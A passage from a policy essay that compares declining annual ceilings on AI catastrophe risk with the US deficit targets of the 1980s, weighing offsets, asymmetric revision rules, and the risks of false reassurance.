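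The weakness of required reductions is that a company could start from a very dangerous level and still comply for years. It would also gain from a high first estimate, because later reductions would be easier to show. Reischauer worried about similar manipulation of budget baselines. A government might use required reductions for the yearly test and keep a fixed ceiling as a backstop.

The rules could make the ceiling harder to loosen than to tighten. A regulator might be able to lower it at once but have to publish its reasons, get a second body's agreement and wait six months before raising it. The waiting period would stop a regulator from loosening the ceiling at the last minute, as Congress did with the targets in 1987, but a legislature could repeal it. The delay would also make honest mistakes harder to correct. If the first ceiling were far too strict, people could lose the benefits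 of safe systems for months. Officials might also set a loose ceiling at the start, knowing they could not easily raise it later.

Finally, a company that exceeded the ceiling could have to offset the excess by meeting lower ceilings later. Under the schedule that falls by a third each year, the ceiling drops from 1 percent to 0.67 percent in the second year. If the risk stays at 1 percent that year, the company exceeds the ceiling by 0.33 percentage points. Keeping the eight-year total unchanged would then require lowering each of the six later ceilings by 27 percent. This would discourage the company from treating a violation as inconsequential, but it would also make the rest of the schedule steeper and more likely to collapse.

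A missed deficit target leaves debt behind, with interest to pay. If a company runs a 1 percent risk for a year and nothing happens, usually nothing comparable remains, unless it has released a model that others can still misuse. Exceeding the ceiling one year doesn't make the next year's risk more harmful. Officials might therefore see little point in the stricter ceilings once the overrun is over, and the company would know this in advance.

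### The case for a schedule that may be revised

A declining ceiling could be worth adopting even if a later government is likely to loosen it. In the hypothetical example, developers who obeyed the looser 1987 schedule would have run a total risk of 4.6 percent over eight years, compared with 8 percent under a flat ceiling. The revision would have given up 1.5 percentage points of the reduction originally planned and kept the other 3.4. The benefit depends on developers obeying the ceiling, and Congress did not keep to its deficit targets.

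Early reductions in risk may also last in a way that early deficit cuts often did not. If a strict ceiling prevents a catastrophe in its second year, loosening the ceiling by the fourth year does not undo that. But the ceiling has to reduce the risk, not just postpone it. Like moving a payday into a different fiscal year, delaying a dangerous training run from December to January lowers one year's total and raises the next year's by the same amount, unless the company uses the time to make the run safer.

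A schedule could also make unpopular decisions easier. Poterba and colleagues point out that legislators could blame a sequester on the earlier Congress that set the targets. A regulator ordering a costly delay could likewise point to a ceiling that its predecessors published years before. And a limit that nobody expects to enforce in full can still help bring people to an agreement, as the threat of a huge sequester did in 1990.

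The strongest reason for doubt is that a ceiling could reassure people while changing little. Penner said it had been quite easy to cheat on the deficit targets, and that when they did bind, "of course they were changed". Reischauer said the law had encouraged cynicism about the honesty of the budget process. If the public believed a ceiling was holding AI risk below 1 percent when assessors had been understating it, they might accept systems they would otherwise have opposed. False reassurance about a deficit was less dangerous, because the Treasury published the true number soon afterward.

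A revisable schedule seems better than a flat ceiling if the first reductions arrive soon and each revision is public. A schedule that requires no reductions in its first few years would reassure people without the early reductions that make the policy worthwhile. The government could also publish the total risk the schedule allows, along with each year's ceiling. In the hypothetical example, a legislature voting for the 1987 revision would then have had to say openly that it was raising the total from 3.1 percent to 4.6 percent, not only moving a deadline by two years.
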